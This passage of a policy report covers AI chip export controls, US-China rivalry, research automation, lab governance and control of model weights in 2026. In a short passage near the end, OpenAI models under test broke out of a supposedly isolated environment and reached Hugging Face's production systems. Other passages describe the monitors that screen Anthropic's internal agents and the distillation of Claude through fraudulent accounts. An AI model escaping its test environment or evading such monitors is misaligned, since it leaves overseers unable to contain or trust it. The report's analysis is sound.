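Meanwhile the administration had begun to charge for permission to sell chips to China. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain weaker chips sold there. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the stronger H200, and in January 2026 BIS moved chips of that class from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). This time the government collected its share through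 a 25% tariff on the chips when they entered the United States, which they had to pass through on their way from Taiwan to China. The government may have required this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

Under the H200 licence terms in the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, and the buyer had to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips.

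*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], November 2026) tightened controls again, this time on remote use. The main new test is whether a data centre provides a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, at one data centre or across several linked ones. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, less than 0.05% of what OpenAI used in December 2025. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

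These are the main US rules in force in December 2026:

| Sale | US requirement |
|---|---|
| H200-class chips to China | Licence, reviewed case by case, with limits on volume and use |
| Stronger chips to China | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Listed chips to a Chinese company in another country | Licence |
| Listed chips to a foreign data centre serving Chinese companies above the threshold | Licence, reviewed case by case |
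| Listed chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence, except for American companies that meet reporting requirements |

BIS chose the five countries in the last row because it sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up in China. BIS also made it harder for factories to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI chip. Otherwise, a Chinese company might have an AI chip made abroad through an intermediary.

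### Nvidia's influence in Washington

The H200 decision followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him* (Occhino, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Huang's efforts to persuade Trump frustrated US national security officials. Nvidia also gave $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom project, according to The Washington Post. Huang acknowledged a donation, but not the amount, in October 2025, two months before Trump announced the H200 sales, though this timing doesn't show that the gift caused the decision.

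Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of affairs, one with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that buys large numbers of Nvidia chips. Investigators have looked into allegations that Megaspeed diverted chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. US officials disagree about whether the former executive cooperated with Chinese intelligence. The FBI assesses that US intelligence doesn't show her to be an officer or asset, and China denies the allegations. Trump publicly pushed for Huang's return, and Nvidia's board reinstated him after 11 days.

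The government released its remote-access rule three days after Huang resigned. BIS had been studying the problem since at least August, so the timing doesn't show that his absence made the rule possible. BIS stated in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen BIS issue a rule it hadn't written.

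All this bears on Farrell and Newman's third condition. The United States has the legal authority and a working licensing office, but in four years its policy has gone from denial to worldwide licensing, then to paid permission, and then to new restrictions. A Chinese company deciding whether to invest in Huawei chips has to plan for all of these policies.

### China's refusals and its rare earths

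Beijing also controls the supply of H200s to Chinese companies. Washington approved sales to ten of them, but the Chinese government introduced its own import licences, granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had to keep most of their American-approved allowances outside the mainland. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by November, awaiting Chinese approval. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

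Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive gave no reason. Beijing wants to reduce China's dependence on American technology and seems willing to leave its companies short of computing power for now to do so.

China has its own chokepoint because it refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in high-performance magnets and many electronic products. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for exports of seven of them. In October it added five more and, for the first time, claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with chips. The October rules also required case-by-case review of exports for use in advanced chipmaking.

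After talks between the two governments, China suspended the October measures for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) also suspended for a year a US rule that extended export controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies. This US concession suggests that the Chinese threat worked.

China is now extending the truce for short periods. On 9 November 2026 it prolonged its suspension of new rare earth controls by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The newsletter Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the April licences for the first seven metals remain in force. China has a separate ban on sending the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, some of which go into semiconductors. It has suspended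 that ban until 27 January 2027, but not for American military users, according to the state-linked Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

### What the controls have achieved

Smuggling has probably been large. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000. The median would be about a third of China's compute, implying a national total of around 2 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million at the time.

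Trade statistics support the idea that chips travel through Southeast Asia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) argue from their own supply-chain data that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At OpenAI's ratio of about 0.9 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, that would be roughly 1.4 million, towards the top of Epoch's range. However, their figure may include chips that arrived in 2026, and they sell the detailed data behind it.

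They also admit that customs figures must be read carefully, because some of the servers are ordinary, unrestricted ones and import and export records never match exactly. Their best evidence that many of the servers contain AI chips is the price. Those recorded in the Indonesian and Malaysian trade cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary servers.

Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad without smuggling. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that BIS was mapping how they did this in August 2026, after the release of Kimi K3 drew attention to it. The November rule seems to have had a quick effect. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their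 chips, and that banks had paused loans. But Nanos and colleagues also point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

The controls have worked best against Chinese chip production. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output might stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch expects memory to become less of a problem by 2030, but it expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind because the company can't get the most advanced manufacturing. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Chinese chips also have worse software, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*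 predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

The gap in models looks smaller than the gap in chips. In the joint British and American tests of July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32% on a benchmark of attacks on known software flaws, up from 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. It still fell well short of the strongest closed models, which achieved the most serious kind of break-in on about 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. They also completed the simulated attack on a corporate network six or seven times in ten attempts, compared with once for Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski judge that the gap on such tasks is real but narrowing. These tests cover only hacking, and Moonshot's model doesn't show everything China can do.

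Chip controls have delayed and redirected Chinese AI but haven't stopped it. A country with 2 million H100-equivalents can still gather enough for a few large training runs. It has much less left over for experiments and for serving users, which is probably where the controls hurt most. The delay can't be measured in months because nobody knows what Chinese developers would have built with unlimited chips.

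Export controls have pushed Chinese companies towards smugglers, foreign data centres and Huawei. The United States can cut off rented computing power by putting pressure on the data centre's owner, but smuggled chips keep working once they arrive. Huawei's production depends on how long the United States and its allies can keep advanced memory and chipmaking machines out of China. If Huawei catches up, the American government will lose much of its power to cut off China's supply of advanced chips, and Nvidia will lose customers it may never get back.

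## Who has the researchers and decides what is trained?

China is short of advanced chips but has many skilled AI researchers. According to Segal, it trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, though the United States attracts the most talented ones. The two countries also produce most of the models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable American models released in 2025, 30 Chinese ones and, in third place, 5 from South Korea. In 2024 the United States had 40 and China 15. Many notable models are well behind the frontier, so these totals better indicate how many capable teams a country has than which country has the best team.

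### Where researchers go and what they cost

Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, with an 80% fall in 2025 alone. These figures imply that arrivals in 2024 were still at about 55% of their 2017 level, so about half of the total drop came in 2025. Woodward and Rogoyski blame recent immigration restrictions for some of the harm to American companies. The figures count only arrivals, so they don't show how many researchers have left. China limits foreign travel by some of its researchers.

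Companies spend heavily to compete for the best researchers. In the summer of 2025 Meta offered a 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years, according to The New York Times. Meta also paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data company whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, then moved to Meta to run its new superintelligence lab. Hardly anyone earns as much as Deitke was offered, but researchers are a large expense even at ordinary lab salaries. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that research staff account for a quarter to half of the cost of developing a frontier model, and chips for half to two-thirds.

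Researchers can change employers easily, partly because California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, doesn't enforce most non-compete clauses. This gives them power over the people who formally run the company. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and within five days he had his job back. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but if those employees had left, OpenAI would have had almost nobody to train its next models.

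A government that took over a developer could have the same problem. Much of what a training team knows is tacit knowledge, which people use without having written it down and often couldn't write down if asked. An experienced researcher may notice early that a training run is going wrong, or guess which small experiment will still work at a thousand times the scale. *The TEA Set* (1974), by the sociologist Harry Collins, followed British laboratories trying to copy a new laser from Canada. None built a working one from written descriptions alone, and those that succeeded had all been in contact with somebody who had already built one.

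Tacit knowledge is hard to requisition because a court can order an engineer to hand over a document and check that she has done so, but can't easily check whether she is giving her best advice about a training run. Money helps up to a point, but Woodward and Rogoyski think it can't by itself buy the know-how the frontier labs have accumulated.

### What governments can afford

Governments need some of these researchers even if they only want to check what companies have built. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. It advertised salaries of up to about £145,000.

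The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year. If each employee cost $250,000 including overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Meta's offer to Deitke was worth about six times that budget per year.

Small teams can still do useful work on a model they have access to. The British and American bodies published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot presented it. Finding out what goes on inside a company is harder. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that public evidence on how far AI research has been automated comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release, which is patchy.

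The most thorough outside look at this in 2026 came from METR, a non-profit evaluator, with Anthropic's permission. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had a right to redact and used it to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence for them.

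Anthropic says it will go further and embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. This would let outsiders see much more, but only with the company's consent. Governments can also compel disclosure, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backs a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report.

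### When the models do the research

Researchers give a company an advantage only as long as it needs them. In its October 2026 filing to go public, Anthropic stated that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, October 2026). Its engineers increasingly direct and review work instead of writing each line.

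Code is only part of the work, so Anthropic also tried to measure research and development as a whole. Its index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The level just below full autonomy is "AI leads", where the model does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Anthropic estimates that in August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, led or collaborated on more than 90%, and did none of it fully autonomously.

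IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, explains how Anthropic got the 26% figure. The company collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated how automated it was.

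An obvious weakness of the index is that Claude rates its own contribution. The other 74% may well include the decisions that matter most, but the index can't show whether it does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported large gaps in the models' ability to choose goals, and senior staff still chose them.

But the models are getting better at research judgement too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude did so 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The researchers may have been choosing worse than usual because of the difficulty. Still, researchers spend much of their day making choices like these.

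METR offers better evidence because it looks at what this automation achieved. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If that is right, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI.

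The uncertainty is large. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when METR includes other labs' models. The tasks also have clear answers, unlike much real work. Summarizing the findings, Globaia notes that the gains come mainly from AI assisting researchers, and that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

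The filing gives another reason not to equate code with progress. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level, far more than METR's doubling. Something other than writing code must be limiting research, perhaps computing power, the time experiments take, or human judgement.

If AI continues to take over research, the people who control the weights and computing power will need researchers less. A government that seized a frontier lab's weights and data centres today could use the models for a large amount of engineering work, but would still need people to choose goals and notice mistakes. Such a seizure becomes more useful as the models improve. Employees would also lose influence, since a threat to resign like the one at OpenAI in 2023 works only if the company can't carry on without them.

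People already see little of what the models do. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters story, reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated system screens every action before it happens, and it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and roughly 50 of those go to human reviewers.

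It isn't clear how soon the remaining human work could disappear. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation by the end of that year. The index covers only a few months, so he is guessing that a steep curve will continue. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

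### Boards, founders and chief scientists

For now, a fairly small number of people decide what a frontier developer trains. Company law gives the board the final say, and the shareholders or other bodies that elect the board some influence over it. These are the arrangements at four American developers:

| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Who has the most power otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust elects the majority | Seven co-founders, with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else |
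| OpenAI | A non-profit foundation appoints them | The same foundation |
| Google | Alphabet's shareholders | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes |
| Meta | Shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes |

Anthropic has the most unusual structure, which Fortune described in October 2026 in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*. The members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who may not directly own company stock, elect most of the board. The founders hold their 50.1% through a single share in a holding company. They keep it even if they give away their other shares, and each has pledged to give away 80% of those. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

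This protects Anthropic from investors who might want it to take more risks for profit, but it also means public shareholders can do very little if they think the trustees or founders are wrong. Shareholders at Google and Meta are in a similar position because the founders' shares carry ten votes each, but neither company has a trust to balance the founders' power.

After OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, its non-profit foundation held 26% of the shares and Microsoft, the largest investor, held about 27%. Only the foundation could appoint and remove directors, so it had more formal control than Microsoft. Microsoft's influence comes more from its contracts and data centres than from its votes.

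Executives and senior researchers, probably not boards, choose training data and decide how many chips an experiment gets. Their choices can matter a lot. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI research compute, and 12% of the compute for research that AI carried out itself. The company calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. No outside body had told Anthropic how much compute to use for safety.

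Chief scientists are also proposing the limits that their own companies would work under. In November 2026 OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested that labs adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and stop at each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For a text of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words),

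loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th token, based on the ones before it. Better predictions mean a lower loss. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with the company's own loss curve. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but described several drawbacks of using loss as a limit. One is that loss covers only pretraining. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to teach models to write code or solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still make its model much more capable.

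A government that wanted to set its own limit might do better to start with computing power. In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) reports that Anthropic considers computing power among the most verifiable inputs to AI research and a possible way to slow development. Inspectors can count chips without understanding the research, though they would still need to know what the chips were being used for.

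### Choices that no legislature made

Developers also decide how their models should behave. OpenAI publishes its decisions in the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's post *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* makes faithfulness the foundation. It says models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of it, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets.

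A developer can train a model to follow such a document. People or other models compare possible answers with the document, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer that fits it best. This training affects the answers users get in every country where the company sells the model.

Suppose an adult asks a model for help planning a ten-day fast, which is legal but can be dangerous. The model could give full instructions because the user is free to choose, refuse because of the danger, or help while urging the user to see a doctor. Most legislatures have never voted on what a chatbot should do here, so the developer decides. The developer fills this gap in the law much as the owner of the printing press in Grossman and Hart's example decides whatever the contract leaves open.

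Legislatures can take some of these decisions back by passing laws, and a customer can choose a different model. But a law can't cover every conversation, and OpenAI has retired much of its detailed guidance on style because it thinks more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. That leaves even more decisions to whoever trains that judgement. Publishing the document at least lets outsiders see what the company intends and criticise it, although a model may not behave as intended.

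### States that build their own models

A state that dislikes these choices can try to train its own model, but the main obstacle is cost. Woodward and Rogoyski expect single training runs for the largest models to pass $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3–5 billion, and a one-gigawatt data centre costs close to $40 billion.

However, improvements in algorithms alone halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer needs about 4% of the original amount after three years. A determined state can therefore always build last year's model, as Woodward and Rogoyski put it, but its adversaries may have a newer one.

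Switzerland shows what a small country can do. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model whose larger version has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb for the computation in a training run is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

which gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The American rule of January 2025 that put export controls on the most advanced closed models started at 10²⁶, about 16 times as much, and the frontier has moved on since. Apertus was never meant to match it. Its developers published the training data and methods as well as the weights, so other researchers can study how they made it.

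South Korea is more ambitious. In August 2025 its government chose five groups of companies to develop national models. The budget was about 530 billion won ($390 million), and the target was 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. In January 2026 the government dropped two of them, NC AI and Naver Cloud. It dropped Naver Cloud partly because the company had used components from a Chinese model. The whole budget equals about three days of what OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. South Korea also has strong technology companies, which helps explain why it ranks third in Stanford HAI's count.

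The United Arab Emirates has much more money. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that it has put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. It has produced the Falcon family of open-weight models, but it still depends on American chips and much American expertise. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company HUMAIN plans to spend over $100 billion and build 2,200 megawatts of data-centre capacity, also within American rules.

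European and British plans rely on much smaller computing clusters than those at the frontier. Each of the European Union's proposed AI gigafactories would have about 100,000 processors, compared with some 550,000 in SpaceX's Colossus 2. A British consortium is training a national open-weight model on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that uses about 5 megawatts. A single frontier training cluster uses 25 to 35 times as much power.

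The United States could afford to build a frontier model but has chosen to work with the companies. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to combine the national laboratories' computers and scientific data and to train AI models for research. The Energy Department announced over $320 million of investment in December, and 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed agreements to take part. One planned machine, Solstice, would have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Each is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, so Solstice would have the equivalent of some 230,000 H100s, or 13% of what OpenAI was using in December 2025. Solstice could train a serious model, but Genesis is for scientific discovery, and the government is relying on companies for much of the AI.

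Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state other than the United States and China is credibly on course to develop frontier AI capability on its own. They cite a think tank's finding that about 70% of national AI projects have at least one foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those partners are American.

### What smaller states can have

States with little AI capability can still get some independence for much less money. Woodward and Rogoyski give these rough costs:

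| What the state gets | Cost |
|---|---|
| Its own computers to run open-weight or licensed models for sensitive work | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Control over its data, and the legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal and administrative |
| Existing models adapted to national languages and needs | Single-digit millions per model |
| People who can test, adapt and operate models | Tens of millions a year |

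Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access to foreign frontier models, including notice before a withdrawal. Critical organisations should use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer states, and keep an open-weight model ready. Small states can also share computers with their neighbours, train more specialists and invest in ordinary cybersecurity. For a state with little money, investing in cybersecurity almost certainly provides more protection today than training a model would.

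Song and colleagues also advise most countries against trying to match the frontier. They argue that a state can't maximise control over its systems, access to the best capability and consistency across its policies all at once. In their view, countries will fall behind mainly by failing to use available AI.

Guarantees of access may not be enough to stop states from building alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation, where the United States kept the ability to deny its GPS service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo at great cost despite decades of alliance with Washington. A promise of access to AI may be even less credible, because both the company and its home government would have to keep it.

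Open-weight models make the cheaper strategy much more useful, but a state has to prepare before it needs them. In July 2026, the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, so Woodward and Rogoyski advise storing lawfully obtained weights locally instead of relying on a hosted service. The state also needs machines that can run the models. Moonshot recommends systems with at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, and serving a whole government would take many more.

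## Who holds the model weights?

The Kimi K3 weights, which a government could store to protect its access to the model, take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). One person can carry them on a portable drive, but whether that person then has frontier AI capability depends on what else they have.

### What a copy gives its holder

Whoever has the weights can run the model, copy it and train it further. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, running a model takes only two other things: its architecture and computing power for inference. The architecture is the structure that the weights fit into. It is harder to keep secret than the weights, and an expert might infer it from them. For inference, RAND cites an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the $78 million cost of training GPT-4 would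 pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

For the largest models, the holder still needs quite a lot of hardware:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters at about 4 bits each, which comes to 1.4 terabytes. Thunder Compute, a chip rental company, gives the same figure. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model alone takes 18 of them. Moonshot recommends 64 chips, which leaves room for users' conversations and makes the answers faster.

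Further training can contribute more to a model's capability than the original weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning, according to Moonshot's launch post. Kimi K3 scored 21% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, in a comparison by the French developer Mistral. Moonshot reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, and Amazon (2026) measured 63.3%. The testers may have used different settings, but that can hardly explain a threefold improvement. Anyone who downloaded Kimi K3 in July had the same starting point, but they would also have needed the chips and Moonshot's training methods to get the same result.

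Weights contain little of that know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says that weights can reveal some of the techniques behind a model. But most of the techniques are in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. An employee can give away an idea over dinner, so know-how is harder to contain than a huge file.

A copy of a model's weights also becomes outdated quickly. Amazon found that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, scored 6.3% on a benchmark of scientific computing tasks. GPT-6 Astra, from later the same year, scored 67.9%.

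### Ownership, custody and access

OpenAI can own a model's weights while they sit on another company's machines and a customer in a third country uses them.

| Position | What it allows | What it doesn't give |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ownership | Licensing the model and suing people who copy it | Physical protection against copying |
| Physical custody | Switching off the machines and possibly copying the weights | A legal right to use them |
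| API access | Sending requests and receiving answers | A copy, or any guarantee of continued service |

Developers protect their ownership mainly through contracts and trade-secret law, since it is unsettled whether copyright covers numbers that a training run produced.

A developer that rents machines has to put its weights on them. It can encrypt the stored files, but the chips can only compute with decrypted weights. Some newer chips decrypt the weights inside a protected area that the data centre's operator can't normally read. RAND also points out that most uses of a model don't require free access to the whole file, so developers can put the weights behind interfaces that make them harder to copy.

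Model weights are within reach of whichever government controls the building where they are stored. If OpenAI runs its models at the planned Abu Dhabi campus, copies of its weights will be in the UAE. Emirati authorities could seize the machines and stop OpenAI's service there, but if the weights were well encrypted, they might get only unreadable files.

US export controls used to distinguish between having a copy of a model's weights and using the model through an API. The January 2025 rule covered weights, and the Commerce Department first treated API access as an export in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

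### Copies inside the US government

The US government has had a copy of at least one OpenAI model on its own hardware since 2025. That January, Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft would install a reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at the nuclear weapons laboratory in Los Alamos. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that Venado was running OpenAI's o3 on a classified network. Scientists at Los Alamos and two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the machine for work such as studying how plutonium ages.

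The laboratory's announcement doesn't mention weights, but o3 couldn't run on Venado unless its weights were there. Venado has 2,560 AI chips of the H100 generation, with about 0.15% of the computing power OpenAI was using in December 2025. That is enough to run o3 for scientists, but far too little to train models at OpenAI's pace.

OpenAI presumably can't disable this copy remotely, though it could cut off an API customer's access. But the announcement describes scientists using o3 and mentions no right to copy or retrain it, and the laboratories depend on OpenAI for newer models.

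Other classified deployments leave the suppliers with more control. In November 2024 Palantir, an American defence software company, began offering Anthropic's Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies in a classified environment on Amazon's cloud. When OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks, it said it would deploy them only through the cloud and keep running its own safety systems.

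These arrangements matter because the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's influence over its models. A fixed copy on an isolated government machine would remove much of that influence, but the model would keep the behaviour Anthropic had already trained into it. It would also fall further behind newer models every month.

### Theft

RAND reported that by 2024 at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly. It cited reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. The true number may be higher, because a thief can copy weights and leave the original untouched, as SecurityWeek noted in 2024.

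The large size of model weights helps defenders because it makes them slower to steal. Copying Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes out of a data centre would take about three and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second and more than two weeks at 10 megabits per second. A developer that limits how fast data can leave therefore has more time to notice a theft. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025, as part of a set of protections that it did not design to stop the most sophisticated state attackers.

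RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six government security specialists and eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies, and defined five levels of security. The fifth should withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states, which can tamper with equipment before it arrives or recruit an employee. RAND argued that companies couldn't yet reach this level and would probably need help from national security agencies. An ordinary company can't vet its staff as an intelligence agency does, and it doesn't know which attacks intelligence agencies have seen.

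Much of the response since then has been further proposals. IFP, a Washington think tank, called for a national sprint to reach the fifth level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework to know-how and identified 44 ways attackers could obtain it. They concluded that the top two levels of protection might also need government support. Developers might have to work in shielded buildings, restrict researchers' travel and adopt government-standard vetting.

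This help would give the home state more influence over the developer. For example, an agency that vets a company's researchers can affect who trains its next model.

Isolating AI systems is difficult even without a foreign attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of an environment the company believed was isolated and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a website that distributes open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski blame inadequate isolation and criticise media reports that the models had "gone rogue". Nobody stole OpenAI's weights, but a developer that wrongly believes a test is isolated could make the same mistake about its weights.

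### Learning from a model's answers

A competitor can get some of the value of a model's weights without having them. In a method known as distillation, it collects the model's answers to many questions and trains its own model, with separate weights, to respond similarly.

Anthropic alleged in February 2026 that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies, and because it holds the account records, outsiders can't easily check the allegation or tell how much Claude's answers improved the Chinese models.

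The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trailed American models so badly at hacking. This is plausible, since a distilled model learns only from the answers the original model gives, and American developers block many requests for help with hacking. But the official British and American assessment of Kimi K3 didn't test this hypothesis.

Imitation only works on models that a developer lets people use. The developer can slow this by closing suspicious accounts, or avoid it by keeping its best model for internal use. Neither measure protects a model whose weights anyone can download.

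### Open-weight models in late 2026

The British and American governments tested Kimi K3 and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the model's weights became public. The leading American models, running without their usual safeguards, did much better than Kimi K3 at hacking, but Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

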